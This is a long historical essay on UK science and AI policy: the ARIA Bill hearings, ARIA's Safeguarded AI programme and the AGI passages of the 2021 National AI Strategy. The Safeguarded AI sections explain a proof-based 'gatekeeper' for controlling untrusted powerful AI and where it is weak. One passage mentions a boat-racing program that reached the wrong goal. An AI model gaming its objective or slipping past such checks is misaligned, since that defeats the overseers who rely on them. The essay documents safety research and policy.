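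The same committee of MPs had reported on the plan on 12 February 2021, before the Bill appeared. Parliament now lists its *Third report* (2021) under the committee's later name, the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee. The MPs supported the agency and, according to Computer Weekly, wanted the government to wait 10 to 15 years for results. But they called the agency "a brand in search of a product" and, according to *Cummings’s UK ARPA vision is ‘brand in search of a product’* (Dunton, 2021), thought it could have only one or two central missions with £800 million.

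At the hearing, Graham Stringer, a Labour member, pointed out to Cummings that ARPA had had a mission, to make the United States safer, while the Bill gave ARIA none. Cummings proposed one: to speed up scientific discovery far beyond the normal pace and to win Britain a strategic advantage in some fields. He said he would keep it "broad and vague". A precise mission suits a project with a known goal, like the moon landing. Licklider's vision was not like that, and Cummings wanted ARIA's managers to spend time finding problems before they tried to solve any. Phillips later made the same case, arguing that nobody setting up ARPA after the first satellite would have told it to create the personal computer industry. If the government already knew what ARIA's mission should be, he said, it could give the job to UKRI.

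Ottoline Leyser, the head of UKRI, agreed with them. Hansard's *Advanced Research and Invention Agency Bill (First sitting)* (2021) records her telling MPs that national priorities were UKRI's responsibility and did not belong in a small, experimental agency. She was less supportive of the idea that ARIA would fix a broken system, as she thought the system was already good and ARIA would add something to it.

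The committee also thought the questions about ARIA's remit and governance would be much simpler if the agency served a clear "client", most likely a government department, according to Times Higher Education's *Ministers must set out remit of ‘high risk’ research funder* (2021). ARPA's client from the start was the Pentagon, which had its own problems to solve and could buy what came out of the research. When Aaron Bell, a Conservative, suggested the health department or the NHS as ARIA's client, Cummings replied that the department's purchasing had been a "total disaster" in 2020. He wanted every department to set aside perhaps 5% of its budget for long-term work of its own. His reply addressed only one possible client and did not explain who would take up ARIA's inventions if no department had asked for them.

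### Money, friends and secrecy

Carol Monaghan of the Scottish National Party asked how an agency with "extreme freedom" would avoid extreme cronyism. The question was topical because in 2020 the government had bought protective equipment without the usual competition, some of it from people with political connections. Cummings answered that the strict rules had collapsed as soon as a crisis came and that the existing system already favoured well-connected people. He also pointed to General Groves, who had spent about 2% of American GDP on the Manhattan Project, often on a handshake. He said that Congress looked at the accounts after the war and was astonished to find no corruption.

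This was not a strong answer. The 2% figure is double the one Cummings had used in March 2019. More importantly, as Monaghan pointed out, Groves ran a single wartime project with a known goal. Anyone could see whether the bomb worked, whereas ARIA's managers would choose among many projects, most of which would fail even if they had chosen honestly. When the MPs asked who should run the agency, Cummings named four people he admired, including Michael Nielsen, whose ideas about research he had drawn on for years, and Stephen Hsu, an old friend. Both were well qualified, but Dawn Butler, a Labour member, observed that Cummings knew the people he was naming. Katherine Fletcher, a Conservative with a background in science, asked how five people at the top could avoid being fooled by cranks, and he said you had to pick the five very carefully.

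The exemption from freedom of information made ARIA harder to check. The government said ARIA would be too small to handle requests. Leyser told the MPs considering the Bill that UKRI received about 30 a month and was happy to answer them. UKRI spent £8 billion a year and ARIA would spend an average of £160 million, so at the same rate per pound ARIA would receive fewer than one request a month. A new and controversial agency would probably attract more, but hardly enough to overwhelm it. Kwasi Kwarteng, the business secretary, who gave evidence after Cummings, relied on the accounts and annual report to hold ARIA to account. Those documents show how much an agency spent, but seldom why it chose one applicant over another.

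Cummings accepted that £800 million was too little for his plans but thought it was enough to start with. He could imagine ARIA growing to £3–5 billion a year if the government gave it large missions. He said it needed freedom more than money to find a few brilliant young people. That was true of Licklider's office, but perhaps less true of some of the things Cummings wanted to fund. He told the committee that ARIA should be able to give somebody with a great idea £50 million a year for ten years. An agency with £160 million a year could fund three such people at a time and little else. Phillips, speaking in 2024, still considered the budget the biggest problem. He expected ARIA to reach £400 million a year in 2025, but even that would be only about the budget of one DARPA office, for a much wider range of subjects. He feared that in ten years people might be unable to tell whether the idea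 had failed or ARIA had lacked the money to fund enough projects.

Cummings was also unhappy with the Bill, but for nearly the opposite reason to the critics. He thought it gave ministers too much control. He wanted the agency to have a director and at most four trustees, and then to be left to run itself. He insisted that it must stay outside UKRI, and said Leyser agreed. Her evidence to the committee was slightly different. According to Research Professional News' *UK Research and Innovation chiefs say new agency must work*, she thought the agency could work well inside UKRI only if it had far more autonomy than UKRI itself. Tooze, a policy officer at the Campaign for Science and Engineering, called the Bill "relatively threadbare" and said it was no help in understanding what the agency was for.

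### What the advisers said about AI

When Stringer asked about a mission, Cummings said he would not "import a bunch of buzzwords like AI, quantum, net zero". He objected to listing subjects because he thought the best ideas would be ones nobody was talking about yet. Licklider's ideas, for example, had not been on the front page of any journal.

A few minutes later, Cummings used DeepMind as an example of what ARIA should fund. Hassabis had gone to California to raise money from investors such as Peter Thiel, because British funders did not think of backing a team with a ten-year vision. Cummings said ARIA should be able to find such a person and pay for the whole project. He knew that DeepMind was trying to build AGI, but he was talking about how the company had raised money and organised research, and he did not mention the dangers of AGI.

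Later in the hearing, Monaghan asked what threats had made him want so much more money for science. He mentioned pandemics, engineered pandemics and nuclear weapons that countries keep ready to launch on warning. He left out AI, which he had put beside these dangers two years earlier, in March 2019. AI came up only as something on which China planned to spend vast sums. He may have expected the MPs to find the subject eccentric. He was also trying not to tell ARIA what to work on, though he made an exception for pandemics, suggesting that somebody should fund home testing, genetic sequencing and vaccines.

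The government's documents from that spring fit the same pattern. The policy statement mentions AI, along with quantum computing and robotics, as a "general purpose" technology with uses in many industries. Its section on security covers the risk of hostile countries obtaining ARIA's inventions, but not the risk that an invention might be dangerous in itself. Under the Bill, ARIA was to consider the economy, innovation and the quality of life. In the first evidence session on the Bill, the head of a prize-giving body praised a wheelchair that uses narrow AI to anticipate its user's movements.

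Phillips's account also suggests that the advisers did not design ARIA with AI safety in mind. By the time he explained the agency's origins to Statecraft in 2024, he had written in the Spectator about researchers who were frightened of superintelligence, and ARIA had announced a programme on that problem. He had good reason to link ARIA's origins to AI safety, but he talked about covid, bureaucracy and the careers of young scientists. The advisers wanted an agency that could fund the next DeepMind, the next internet, or something nobody had thought of.

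### The gatekeeper

ARIA came to AI safety through one of its first programme directors, David Dalrymple, a software engineer known online as davidad. He had been working at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, which studied existential risk. He had sketched his plan before ARIA opened, in *An Open Agency Architecture for Safe Transformative AI*, which he called an early draft of an approach to alignment. The *Open Agency Architecture* page on LessWrong, the rationalists' main forum, dates the draft to 20 December 2022. He later added a note that his ARIA plan had largely replaced it.

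The new version began with the statement, signed by leading AI researchers and company heads, that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. Dalrymple (2024), in *Safeguarded AI*, argued that the usual safety tests could not do this. Testers ask a model many questions, or have experts try to make it misbehave, and release it if nothing goes badly wrong. They learn much more from finding a fault than from finding none. By the usual statistical standard, a system that passes 10,000 random tests may still fail up to about three times in 10,000. Even that limit applies only to situations like those in the tests, and users will put the system into others.

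Dalrymple wanted a proof instead. One of his examples was an AI that balances supply and demand on an electricity grid. The scheme has three main steps:

1. Engineers, with AI to help them, write a mathematical model of the grid, including the ways in which it can fail. They also state what counts as safe, as a number. For instance, the chance that the AI harms somebody who would have been unharmed if it had done nothing must be below 1 in 10,000. People check every change to the model and the requirement.
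2. A powerful AI is the starting point for a smaller task, which is to train a controller for the grid whose behaviour is easy to prove things about.
3. Another powerful AI searches for a proof that the controller meets the requirement from every starting condition the model allows. It writes the proof out as a certificate, and a simple program checks each step.

If the certificate passes, the operator can use the controller. Dalrymple called this arrangement a "gatekeeper". Its appeal is that nobody has to trust the AI that found the proof, because checking a proof does not take more than human intelligence, even if finding one may.

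The first step is the weak point, because the proof is about the model of the grid rather than the grid itself. If the engineers forget that one storm can bring down two power lines, the grid may fail even though the proof is valid. Engineers know most of what can go wrong with a grid, but nobody knows how to write down everything that an AI giving advice or doing scientific research might affect, or every kind of harm it might cause. Dalrymple listed this as the first of three objections that the programme should overcome. The others were that provably safe systems would perform worse than ordinary ones, and that nobody would use them even if they performed well.

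Dalrymple's largest ambition was political. He thought that companies and governments raced towards more powerful AI partly because no safer route looked worth taking. In his simplified model, a safe route could become an equilibrium, with everybody keeping to it as long as the others did, if it took less than 15 years and yielded more than 5% of the value of unrestricted AI along the way. Cummings had described the same race in 2019 and found no way to stop it. Dalrymple's answer depends on a safe route meeting both conditions, and on everyone being able to see whether a rival has cheated.

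Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, joined the Safeguarded AI programme as scientific director in August 2024, according to ARIA's *Yoshua Bengio joins Safeguarded AI as Scientific Director* (2024). The programme paid mostly for mathematics and computer science. ARIA's *Funded projects* lists teams at Oxford, Edinburgh, York and elsewhere that work on how to model uncertain systems and prove things about them. One project, now finished, was on the mathematical theory of alignment.

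### How the programme changed

ARIA had set aside £18 million for machine learning teams to train AI systems for the gatekeeper, but dropped the plan because AI was improving so quickly. In ARIA's interview *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (November 2025), Dalrymple said that every leading model of the past year had been better than he expected, and that the companies would soon develop most of what he needed anyway. Shortly before applications closed, he told two colleagues that he would probably choose none of the teams. One of them, ARIA's chief technology officer, asked, "What if we just stop it right now?" They rang the chief executive, who agreed. ARIA redirected the money to software tools for writing and checking proofs.

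The story closely resembles the one about the ARPANET, and it describes the kind of decision that Cummings and Phillips said an ordinary funder could not make. Teams that had spent weeks on their applications may have had a less favourable view of it.

In 2026, Nora Ammann, who had helped run the programme from the start, replaced Dalrymple as director, and he became an adviser. ARIA also cancelled the next round of work on power grids, supply chains and similar areas, and turned to cybersecurity. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* explains that the original plan had assumed companies might not make the most dangerous AI openly available, which would have let a gatekeeper stand between it and the public, but companies had made it available.

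In *Safeguarded AI*, the revised plan of May 2026, Ammann added that international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely. The programme now aims to help society withstand powerful AI, mainly by using AI to write software that provably does what it should. She cited a test in which Claude Opus 4.6, a model from the American company Anthropic, rebuilt a 16,000-line program on its own, a job that would take a human engineer between 2 and 17 weeks. A proof checker, unlike a person, can check code at that speed. DARPA had already shown, on a helicopter and other systems, that software with such proofs could resist skilled attackers. Kathleen Fisher, who led that DARPA project, now runs ARIA.

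This work is useful and more likely to succeed than the original plan, but it is further from the alignment problem. Dalrymple had wanted a method that would be safe even if nobody could trust the most powerful systems. Ammann's plan still avoids blind trust in AI, but it includes monitoring progress in alignment, since the tools will work better if the models are reliable. The programme is due to end in late 2027. In 2026 it was still inviting proposals on cybersecurity, and ARIA had moved it from the research area "Mathematics for Safe AI" to "Trust Everything, Everywhere", alongside a newer programme, Scaling Trust.

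### Concern or freedom

There are some links between the advisers and Safeguarded AI. Dalrymple published his draft on a forum founded by Yudkowsky, who had supplied much of Cummings's argument about AGI. Phillips said that ARIA's first chief executive, Ilan Gur, and its chairman, Matt Clifford, who later advised the government on AI, sometimes asked for his opinion. He could have told them what AI researchers had told him. But neither he nor anyone else is known to have said that he suggested an AI safety programme, and Dalrymple arrived with his own plan, as the policy statement had said managers should.

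ARIA has its freedom because of the advisers, and the programme would have been hard to start without that freedom. A committee of established scientists might well have turned down an engineer who proposed to prevent human extinction with category theory, a very abstract branch of mathematics. A minister asked to approve the subject in 2023 might have found it embarrassing. Neither had a veto at ARIA. In this sense the agency worked as Cummings had hoped, on a subject he had cared about, though someone else chose it.

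The same freedom let ARIA move away from that subject two years later, after a short conversation. The advisers could have ensured that Britain kept working on the alignment problem only by writing it into the agency's mission, but they had spent a year arguing that the agency should not have a mission.

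## Did the advisers' concern reach the government's AI policy documents?

A version of the advisers' concern reached one document, the National AI Strategy of 22 September 2021. In it, the government said it took the long-term risk of AGI seriously, and it gave the subject about 600 words in some 65 pages. Cummings had left ten months earlier. No adviser or official appears to have said publicly who added the wording. It resembles the proposals of a group of Oxford and Cambridge researchers more closely than anything Cummings had written, but Phillips was still in Number 10 and could have supported it or even asked for it.

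### From the R&D Roadmap to the Innovation Strategy

Cummings and Phillips were both in post when the UK Government launched its plan for science funding, the *UK Research and Development Roadmap* (2020), on 1 July 2020. In its press release, *Government fires up R&D across the country* (2020), the business secretary promised to attract scientists from abroad, cut needless bureaucracy and make Britain a "science superpower". The plan also repeated the commitment to an agency modelled on ARPA, though the University of Edinburgh's research office noted that it gave little detail. The advisers' ideas about science are easy to recognise in these announced aims, but the aims did not include AGI.

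The AI Council, the independent committee that advised ministers, was meanwhile preparing its own plan. It began in June 2020, according to one of its slide presentations, so the work overlapped with Cummings's last five months in office. The council published its *AI Roadmap* on 6 January 2021 (AI Council, 2021). The 16 recommendations included more public money for research, a ten-year programme of training in AI, easier access to data, and wider use of AI by companies, hospitals and the armed forces. The council's main request was for a national AI strategy.

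The council did not mention AGI or existential risk. It wanted the government to plan for "the next 10-50 years", long enough to cover the dates that Shane Legg of DeepMind had given for human-level AI. Its reason, however, was that public support should keep up with a fast-moving science. It came closest to the alignment problem when it suggested a "moonshot", an ambitious research programme with a single goal, to find ways to make AI safe and explainable. Its reason was to speed up the use of AI in many industries. The council also wanted every child to learn the basics of AI, partly to protect the public from hype and "misplaced fear".

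Some people who helped with the roadmap knew the argument about AGI very well. Marc Warner was a member of the council, and the council thanked Hassabis and Stuart Russell, whose 2019 book was about how to keep very capable machines under human control. Either none of them raised the subject or the council left it out.

Six weeks later two ministers replied to a House of Lords committee that had been following AI policy since 2018. Their reply, *Government Response to the House of Lords Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence* (2021), covers data, ethics, jobs, regulation, autonomous weapons and visas. It doesn't mention AGI or long-term safety, but the Lords had made no recommendation about either, so the omission is weak evidence of what the government thought. The ministers did cite Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, but for a survey of where AI researchers would like to work,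 in which 35% thought they might move to Britain and 58% to America.

The Integrated Review of foreign and defence policy, on which Cummings had worked, followed in March 2021. In its section on resilience, which is close to one of his themes, the government promised to prepare for "low-probability, catastrophic-impact threats" and to publish a national resilience strategy. On AI, it promised a new national strategy and a defence centre to speed up the technology's adoption.

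In *Future Proof*, a report on the gravest dangers facing Britain, Ord, Mercer and Dannreuther (2021) called the review "surprisingly light on AI". They were looking for signs that the government cared about AI safety, and they praised the ones they found, even the data regulator's advice on auditing algorithms. None of the signs they listed was about AGI. If an official paper had discussed AGI before June 2021, they would probably have mentioned it.

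The government's Innovation Strategy, published in July 2021, named AI as one of seven families of technology in which Britain should keep a lead. Officials chose the seven by considering British research strength, industrial capacity and opportunities abroad, according to a footnote in the later National AI Strategy. They wanted technologies that would make the country richer and more secure, and a technology's danger was not one of the criteria.

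### The AGI passages in the National AI Strategy

The Office for AI, a unit shared by the business and culture departments, was responsible for the UK Government's *National AI Strategy* (2021). The strategy is mostly about growth. In a joint foreword, the two secretaries of state promised to make Britain a "global AI superpower" with the most "pro-innovation" regulation in the world. AGI does not appear in the foreword or the executive summary.

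AGI comes up on page 17, under the heading "The longer term". The passage begins with a caution about predictions, because enthusiasm for AI had repeatedly given way to "AI winters" since the 1950s as the promised results stayed about 20 years away. AGI might therefore seem like science fiction, but concern about systems that do not share human aims was "by no means restricted to the fringes of the field". The government's "first focus" was on the AI that already existed, but it took "the firm stance" that it was critical to watch the technology, take the possibility of AGI seriously, and steer AI in a "peaceful, human-aligned direction".

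In the rest of the passage, the government wrote that full AGI would transform almost every part of life, but that other problems could arrive much sooner. It compared AI with the combustion engine, the car, the computer and the internet, and wrote that AI could change the world as they had, long before any system "wakes up". That phrase misses the point of the worry. OpenAI's boat-racing program did not need to be conscious to find its lagoon, and a machine that is very good at reaching the wrong goal is dangerous whether or not it is conscious.

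The passage has three footnotes. One cites Russell's book, *Human Compatible*, and another cites a 2016 magazine article, *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence*, which Russell wrote with the political scientist Allan Dafoe. The words "existential risk" appear in connection with the strategy's discussion of AGI only in that article's title. The remaining footnote cites a GCHQ paper on the ethics of using AI in intelligence work, a subject that has little to do with AGI.

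The government's best-known commitment is on page 60 of the National AI Strategy, in the last section before the closing remarks. The government wrote that it took seriously "the long term risk of non-aligned Artificial General Intelligence" and the unforeseeable changes such a system would bring to Britain and the world. The next sentence turns to existing dangers, such as deepfakes, misinformation from authoritarian governments, and attacks on critical infrastructure. The government then returned briefly to the risks of "unsafe future versions of the technology itself" and said what it would do.

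| Promise | Who was to do it | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Coordinate work across government to assess long-term AI safety and risks, including a look at technical expertise in government and the value of research infrastructure | Office for AI | None |
| Set up horizon scanning, a systematic watch for future developments, to make government more aware of AI safety | Not stated | Six months |
| Monitor progress in AI more precisely and promptly | "The government" | None |
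| Use powers over investments to reduce the risk from a few "potentially concerning actors" | "The government" | Continuing |
| Review the approach to emerging technologies | Not stated; part of the National Resilience Strategy | None |
| Explain how the armed forces will develop and use AI | Ministry of Defence | Three months |
| Support safety through research on the theory of AI | National AI Research and Innovation Programme | A year or more |
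| Consider both narrow and more general AI as a "top-level security issue" | Central government and the national security agencies | None |
| Learn from security officials, the armed forces and leading researchers how to prevent catastrophic risks | Not stated | A year or more |

Most of these are promises that officials would assess, monitor, review or consider something, and nothing on the list would have required an AI company to do anything. Several of the promises are not assigned to anyone in particular, which makes it hard to hold anyone to them. The last promise, to work with researchers, is worded differently in two places. In the governance chapter, the purpose is to learn how to "anticipate and prevent catastrophic risks". In the summary at the front, it is to learn what the public sector can do to "safely advance AI" as well as to reduce those risks.

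Of the 39 actions in that summary, two are about long-term safety or catastrophic risk. The UK Government attached no money to either, although elsewhere in the strategy it listed more than £2.3 billion of investment in AI since 2014. The comparison is a little unfair, because the £2.3 billion was already promised or spent, and the Treasury was due to set new budgets a few weeks later. Even so, the safety promises could not have cost much, and a small sum would have shown that somebody had planned how to carry them out.

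A later reader could easily overlook the passages. In a history of British AI policy, the AI Now Institute, an American research group critical of large technology companies, described the 2021 strategy as an effort to spread the benefits of AI and win public trust. It dated the government's turn to AI safety to 2023.

### The case for Number 10

Cummings almost certainly did not write the AI strategy. He left in November 2020, and ministers were still considering whether to have a strategy when they replied to the Lords on 22 February 2021. He could have influenced it only through people he had hired or persuaded, and of the other advisers, only Mirza and Phillips were still in post when it was published.

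Phillips had the opportunity to influence the documents, since the subject fell within his brief and he could comment on officials' drafts. A strategy that commits several departments normally goes to all of them and to Number 10 before ministers publish it, so someone at Number 10 almost certainly read the AGI passages and accepted them.

Someone from Number 10 also attended the meeting where the AI Council discussed the strategy. The council's *Minutes* (2021) for 18 May, Warner's last day, list Logan Graham as an observer from 10DS, Warner's data science team. They do not record anything he said.

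Some of the content is what one would expect if an adviser had contributed to it. Phillips complained that government often lacked technical expertise, and the Office for AI was to evaluate that expertise. Cummings complained that the intelligence agencies had not focused on AI, and the government promised to consider it as a top-level security issue. The Office for AI, which answered to two economic departments, could not have made the security promise alone. Somebody closer to the centre of government must have agreed to it, but national security officials in the Cabinet Office could have done so without any political adviser's involvement.

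Other parts are a poor match for the advisers' views. The AGI passages do not mention leaks from laboratories, a race between America and China or a new global institution, which were Cummings's main themes in March 2019. If Phillips had already heard the researchers' private warnings about superintelligence by the summer of 2021, and was free to write what he liked, he is unlikely to have begun by reminding readers that AI's promises were always 20 years away. But he may not have had that freedom, and officials could have accepted his point and added cautions of their own.

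The advisers' later silence is weak evidence that they did not influence the government's published commitment on AGI. Neither Cummings nor Phillips is known to have taken credit for it, even when both were talking about AI in 2023, though it would have been far better proof of foresight than Cummings's OpenAI T-shirt. Phillips may have thought it improper to claim authorship of a ministerial document, but that explanation is less likely for Cummings, who has seldom been so reticent.

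### The case for the Oxford and Cambridge researchers

Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, and his colleagues published *Future Proof* on 2 June 2021, sixteen weeks before the strategy. Ord had estimated the chance of an existential catastrophe in the next hundred years at one in six. His main co-authors ran the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a small think tank in London. Most of the other eight contributors worked at Ord's institute or at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk. Axios' *The world needs a chief risk officer* (2021) recommended the report as required reading for leaders everywhere.

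The researchers wanted the government to prepare for "extreme risks" while the memory of covid was still fresh. By this they meant disasters that could kill at least a tenth of humanity. They concentrated on biology and AI because governments already paid more attention to climate change and nuclear weapons. On AI, they cited a survey of several hundred scientists whose median guess was that AI would reach human-level intelligence by 2040, and warned that such a system would be an extreme risk if it did not share human objectives and values. They also stressed that careless or malicious use of existing AI could already contribute to a catastrophe.

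The researchers thought reducing existential risk would be cheap. The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk publicised Ord's estimate that the world spent about $100 million a year on it, less than it spent on ice cream. *Future Proof* proposed only measures that a department could carry out within a year. It gave costs for many of them and named the "upcoming AI strategy" as a place to include them.

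| Proposal in *Future Proof* | Yearly cost | Nearest promise in the strategy's AGI passages |
|---|---|---|
| Track and anticipate progress in AI | £600,000 | Monitor progress more precisely and promptly |
| Bring technical experts into government | £1.5 million | Evaluate technical expertise in government |
| Give safety and other socially useful research free computing power | £35 million | Evaluate research infrastructure |
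| Fund more research on AI safety | Not costed | Support safety through research on AI theory |
| Test AI systems for weaknesses throughout their use | £200,000 | None |
| Keep AI out of the control of nuclear weapons | Not costed | None |
| Change the Ministry of Defence's definition of autonomous weapons | Not costed | None |

The government took up four of the seven proposals in some form, but it left out the costs and usually promised only to look into the action proposed. In the last proposal, Ord and colleagues objected to a British definition that only a machine of almost human intelligence could meet. The government may have seen no need to act on this, because it had told the Lords in February that it now used NATO's definition.

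Several of the matches are weak evidence by themselves. On 18 May, two weeks before *Future Proof* appeared, Patrick Vallance, the chief scientific adviser, told the AI Council about plans for horizon scanning in science and technology, which had come out of the Integrated Review. The AI Council had also asked for more computing power and for officials who understood AI.

One match is harder to explain away. The Office for AI was to consider "the value of research infrastructure" as part of assessing long-term AI safety, although computers and laboratories do not obviously help an official judge a risk decades off. The phrase makes sense in light of *Future Proof*, where the researchers asked for a pool of computing power because academics who study safety could not afford the machines that companies use. The AI Council wanted infrastructure to support innovation and had not connected it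 with long-term safety.

The vocabulary supports the same conclusion. The government wrote of "the extreme risks that could be made real with AGI", using the researchers' term. Dafoe, whose article it cited, had gone on to found the centre for AI governance at the Future of Humanity Institute. Markus Anderljung, one of three specialists who contributed to the AI chapter of *Future Proof*, worked at that centre. Russell's book is weaker evidence, because everyone who might have written the passages had reason to know his work. Cummings had quoted him in 2019, and the AI Council had thanked him in its roadmap.

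The researchers also had ways to reach the drafters. Two of the three lead authors had worked in government, one of them in the Cabinet Office. Ord's biography in the report lists the Prime Minister's Office among the bodies he had advised, but does not give the date or the subject. He may have spoken to Phillips, or to someone with no connection to the advisers.

When the strategy came out, Ord and the Cambridge centre's director, Ó hÉigeartaigh, welcomed it in a joint statement. They highlighted its commitments on horizon scanning, monitoring progress, safety research and computing power, nearly the same list as in *Future Proof*, and called on the government to pay for them in the coming Spending Review. They offered to help but did not claim to have helped already. People who advise governments often keep quiet about it so that they will be asked again, so this silence is not strong evidence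 either way. They evidently did not think all their proposals had succeeded, since in February 2022 they and Angus Mercer were still endorsing *Future Proof*'s "costed, actionable recommendations" in the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk's *Extreme Risks and the UK National Resilience Strategy*.

Other people credited *Future Proof* with influencing British policy. An effective altruist wrote in an online discussion that it had done so at the highest level, and gave the strategy's section on AGI as the example. The writer mentioned no meeting, draft or official who had read the report, and the claim appears to rest on the visible resemblance between the two documents. Another reader on a similar forum was so impressed by the safety section that they concluded the government must have had good advice, but didn't say from whom.

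### The case for the AI Council and the Office for AI

The AI Council is the only group the government thanked by name for its part in the strategy, and it had the most regular access to the people writing it. Its members held round-table discussions for the Office for AI in the spring of 2021, and the council and the Alan Turing Institute, the national centre for AI research, surveyed people who worked in the field. At the council's meeting on 18 May, the official in charge of the strategy described its "emerging themes" and members responded. Marc Warner and Lila Ibrahim, DeepMind's chief operating officer, were both there.

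If the council had been the source, its papers should show some earlier interest in AGI. The roadmap of January 2021 does not, and neither do the May minutes, which name only diversity and public trust as themes. But the secretariat condensed a 90-minute meeting into a few pages and recorded the conversation about the strategy only as "a discussion followed". Ibrahim or Warner could have spoken about AGI for ten minutes without the minutes showing it. The discussion may have gone further at the round tables, where people had more time to talk.

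The officials who wrote the strategy are a more likely source of its AGI passages than the council. The text often reads like the work of someone who wanted to include AGI without alarming a minister, and it follows each statement about the distant future with a reassurance about the present. The main task went to the Office for AI, as one might expect if that office was choosing. The remark about systems waking up also suggests a generalist wrote it, since an alignment researcher would probably have avoided it.

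An official who had read Russell and *Future Proof* could have written nearly everything in the two passages without help from Number 10. It seems less likely that one official alone could have committed the government to a "firm stance" on a subject that the prime minister had joked about at the United Nations two years earlier. Senior people would have had to agree with the commitment or fail to read page 17 closely.

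### The likeliest origin, and the records that would settle it

The three explanations are compatible, because the few people involved knew one another. Ord had advised Number 10, Number 10 sent an observer to the AI Council, and the council had consulted Russell. Most likely, the researchers supplied much of the substance, officials in the Office for AI put it into words, and Number 10 agreed to it. The evidence for the researchers' role is in the text itself, while the evidence for the advisers' role is that Phillips held a relevant job at the time and, by his own later account, was worried.

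Phillips's part could therefore have been as small as reading the passages and not objecting, or as large as insisting on them when others wanted them out. The published strategy would look the same either way. The government might also have written something about AGI even if Cummings had never worked in Number 10, because the researchers had their own reasons to lobby for it and their own contacts in Whitehall.

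Successive drafts of the strategy would resolve most of this. If the AGI passages were already in a draft from May 2021, *Future Proof* cannot have prompted them, although its authors might have spoken to officials before publication. If the passages first appeared in June or July, the case for the researchers' influence would be much stronger. If they first appeared in August or September, after the text had gone to Number 10, Phillips would be the most likely source, and the comments Number 10 sent back would show whether he was responsible. Notes of the AI Council's round tables would show whether anyone there raised AGI. Letters and emails between the Centre for Long-Term Resilience and the Office for AI would show who approached whom.

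Anyone can request these papers under the Freedom of Information Act, but departments can withhold material on how they developed a policy if they judge that this serves the public interest. Departments normally transfer records worth keeping to the National Archives after 20 years, which here means 2041. Phillips or one of the officials could explain what happened much sooner. A dated draft would be better evidence, because knowing how important the subject became may influence what people say now.

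## Did the interest fade after the advisers left?

The advisers left behind little official work on AGI. Phillips, the last of them to go, told the Guardian in May 2023 that "nothing has been done for the last three to four years". That month Rishi Sunak, prime minister since October 2022, discussed existential threats from AI with the heads of three laboratories, and in November his government opened an institute to test new AI systems for dangers. ChatGPT, the laboratories and Sunak's enthusiasm explain most of this change. But some of the people who carried it out had worked with Cummings or in Johnson's Number 10, and they copied a way of working the government had tried during the pandemic.

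### What went when Cummings went

Three weeks after Cummings left, journalists could not tell how much of his work would last. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism's *What now for Downing Street’s data revolution?* (2020) judged that he had never achieved the digital government he wanted, but that "the cogs he set in motion" were still turning. The bureau had seen a leaked plan to modernise the civil service, which would have made sharing data, rather than protecting it, the norm. Meanwhile, the Treasury had dropped the long-term spending review meant to fund the replacement of old computer systems, and set budgets for one year only. The article is useful as an account from the time, but it is about data and does not discuss AGI.

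In 2023 Cummings told Patel that the government had closed the Vaccine Taskforce, which bought and organised Britain's covid vaccines, and had stopped monitoring sewage for signs of disease. It had also more or less abandoned rapid testing, he said, and then forgotten to order enough tests for the following year. He said that almost all the people who had most often been right in 2020 had left, while many who had been wrong received honours and promotions. He added that Number 10 and the Cabinet Office were still arguing about file-sharing software after four years, and had decided to pay consultants millions of pounds to study the question for another year.

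Some of this was bound to happen, since the Vaccine Taskforce was an emergency body and the emergency had passed. However, the departures are documented, and everything on Cummings's list concerns the pandemic or the way Number 10 worked. He named no meeting, team or project on AGI that his successors had stopped, though he would have had every reason to complain about the fate of any he had left behind.

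He also explained why his arrangements were fragile. In March 2020, when hospitals urgently needed protective equipment from China, Johnson had to order officials to ignore the usual rules and accept legal responsibility himself. He later freed the Vaccine Taskforce from the procurement rules. Only a prime minister could give such orders, so the old rules returned as soon as the prime minister stopped insisting. In 2021 people brought legal actions over the vaccine and testing programmes, and Cummings thought officials concluded that it was safer to be slow. The advisers' interest in AGI was even easier to lose because it existed mostly in conversation, and no official had a budget or team to defend.

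Phillips was the main source of continuity. He stayed for 22 months after Cummings left, long enough to see the National AI Strategy published and the ARIA Bill become law. But he was one adviser with a very wide brief, under a prime minister who spent much of his time trying to stay in office. When Phillips left in September 2022, none of the original four remained.

### Phillips's verdict and the 2021 strategy

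Three to four years before May 2023 is some time between May 2019 and May 2020, so Phillips's "nothing" covers almost all of his own time in government and most or all of Cummings's. If he was right, the advisers got nothing done about AI even while they were in government, so there was no progress for their successors to lose. This makes the remark more believable, because former advisers usually say the problems began after they left.

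Phillips's verdict is too harsh if taken literally, because the 2021 strategy had at least committed officials to assessing the long-term risk of AGI. The Ministry of Defence also kept one of the strategy's promises in June 2022, about six months late, when it explained how the armed forces would use AI. The verdict is fair if "done" means paying people to reduce the danger, since the government attached no money to the strategy's promises on long-term safety. Phillips also had a reason to be blunt in May 2023, because he was about to publish his own proposals.

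### The meeting of 24 May 2023

In March 2023 the government was still mainly trying to attract AI companies. Hayward (2023), in *Is the government's approach to AI hardening?*, recalls that a white paper published that month called for light regulation, so that more firms would follow DeepMind in choosing Britain. Over the next few weeks some scientists gave apocalyptic warnings, ChatGPT alarmed the public, and the government began telling journalists that it would take a harder line. On 12 June Sunak gave a speech about "safe AI".

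The turning point came on 24 May 2023, when Sunak and his officials met Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic in the cabinet room (Perrigo, *Ground zero for AI safety*, 2025). Sunak and the three men issued a joint statement, *PM meeting with leading CEOs in AI* (UK government, 2023), which said they had discussed risks "ranging from disinformation and national security, to existential threats". The Guardian reported that Number 10 had acknowledged the existential risk from AI "for the first time".

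The Guardian's report and the 2021 strategy do not really conflict. Two departments issued the strategy and avoided the word "existential" in their own text on AGI. The prime minister used the word himself in his statement of May 2023.

In another way the statement was weaker than the strategy. Sunak and his visitors said only that they had discussed existential threats and voluntary measures the laboratories were considering, but did not say how likely such threats were. In 2021 the government had at least taken a position and given officials tasks. Few people noticed those passages because they were deep inside a long document and hardly anyone outside the field had used a language model then.

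Neither document compares with setting up an organisation, which the government did in November.

| | National AI Strategy, September 2021 | Sunak's statement, May 2023 | AI Safety Institute, November 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who was behind it | Two departments | The prime minister and three company heads | The prime minister |
| What it committed the government to | Assessing and monitoring long-term risks | Working with the laboratories | Testing new AI systems |
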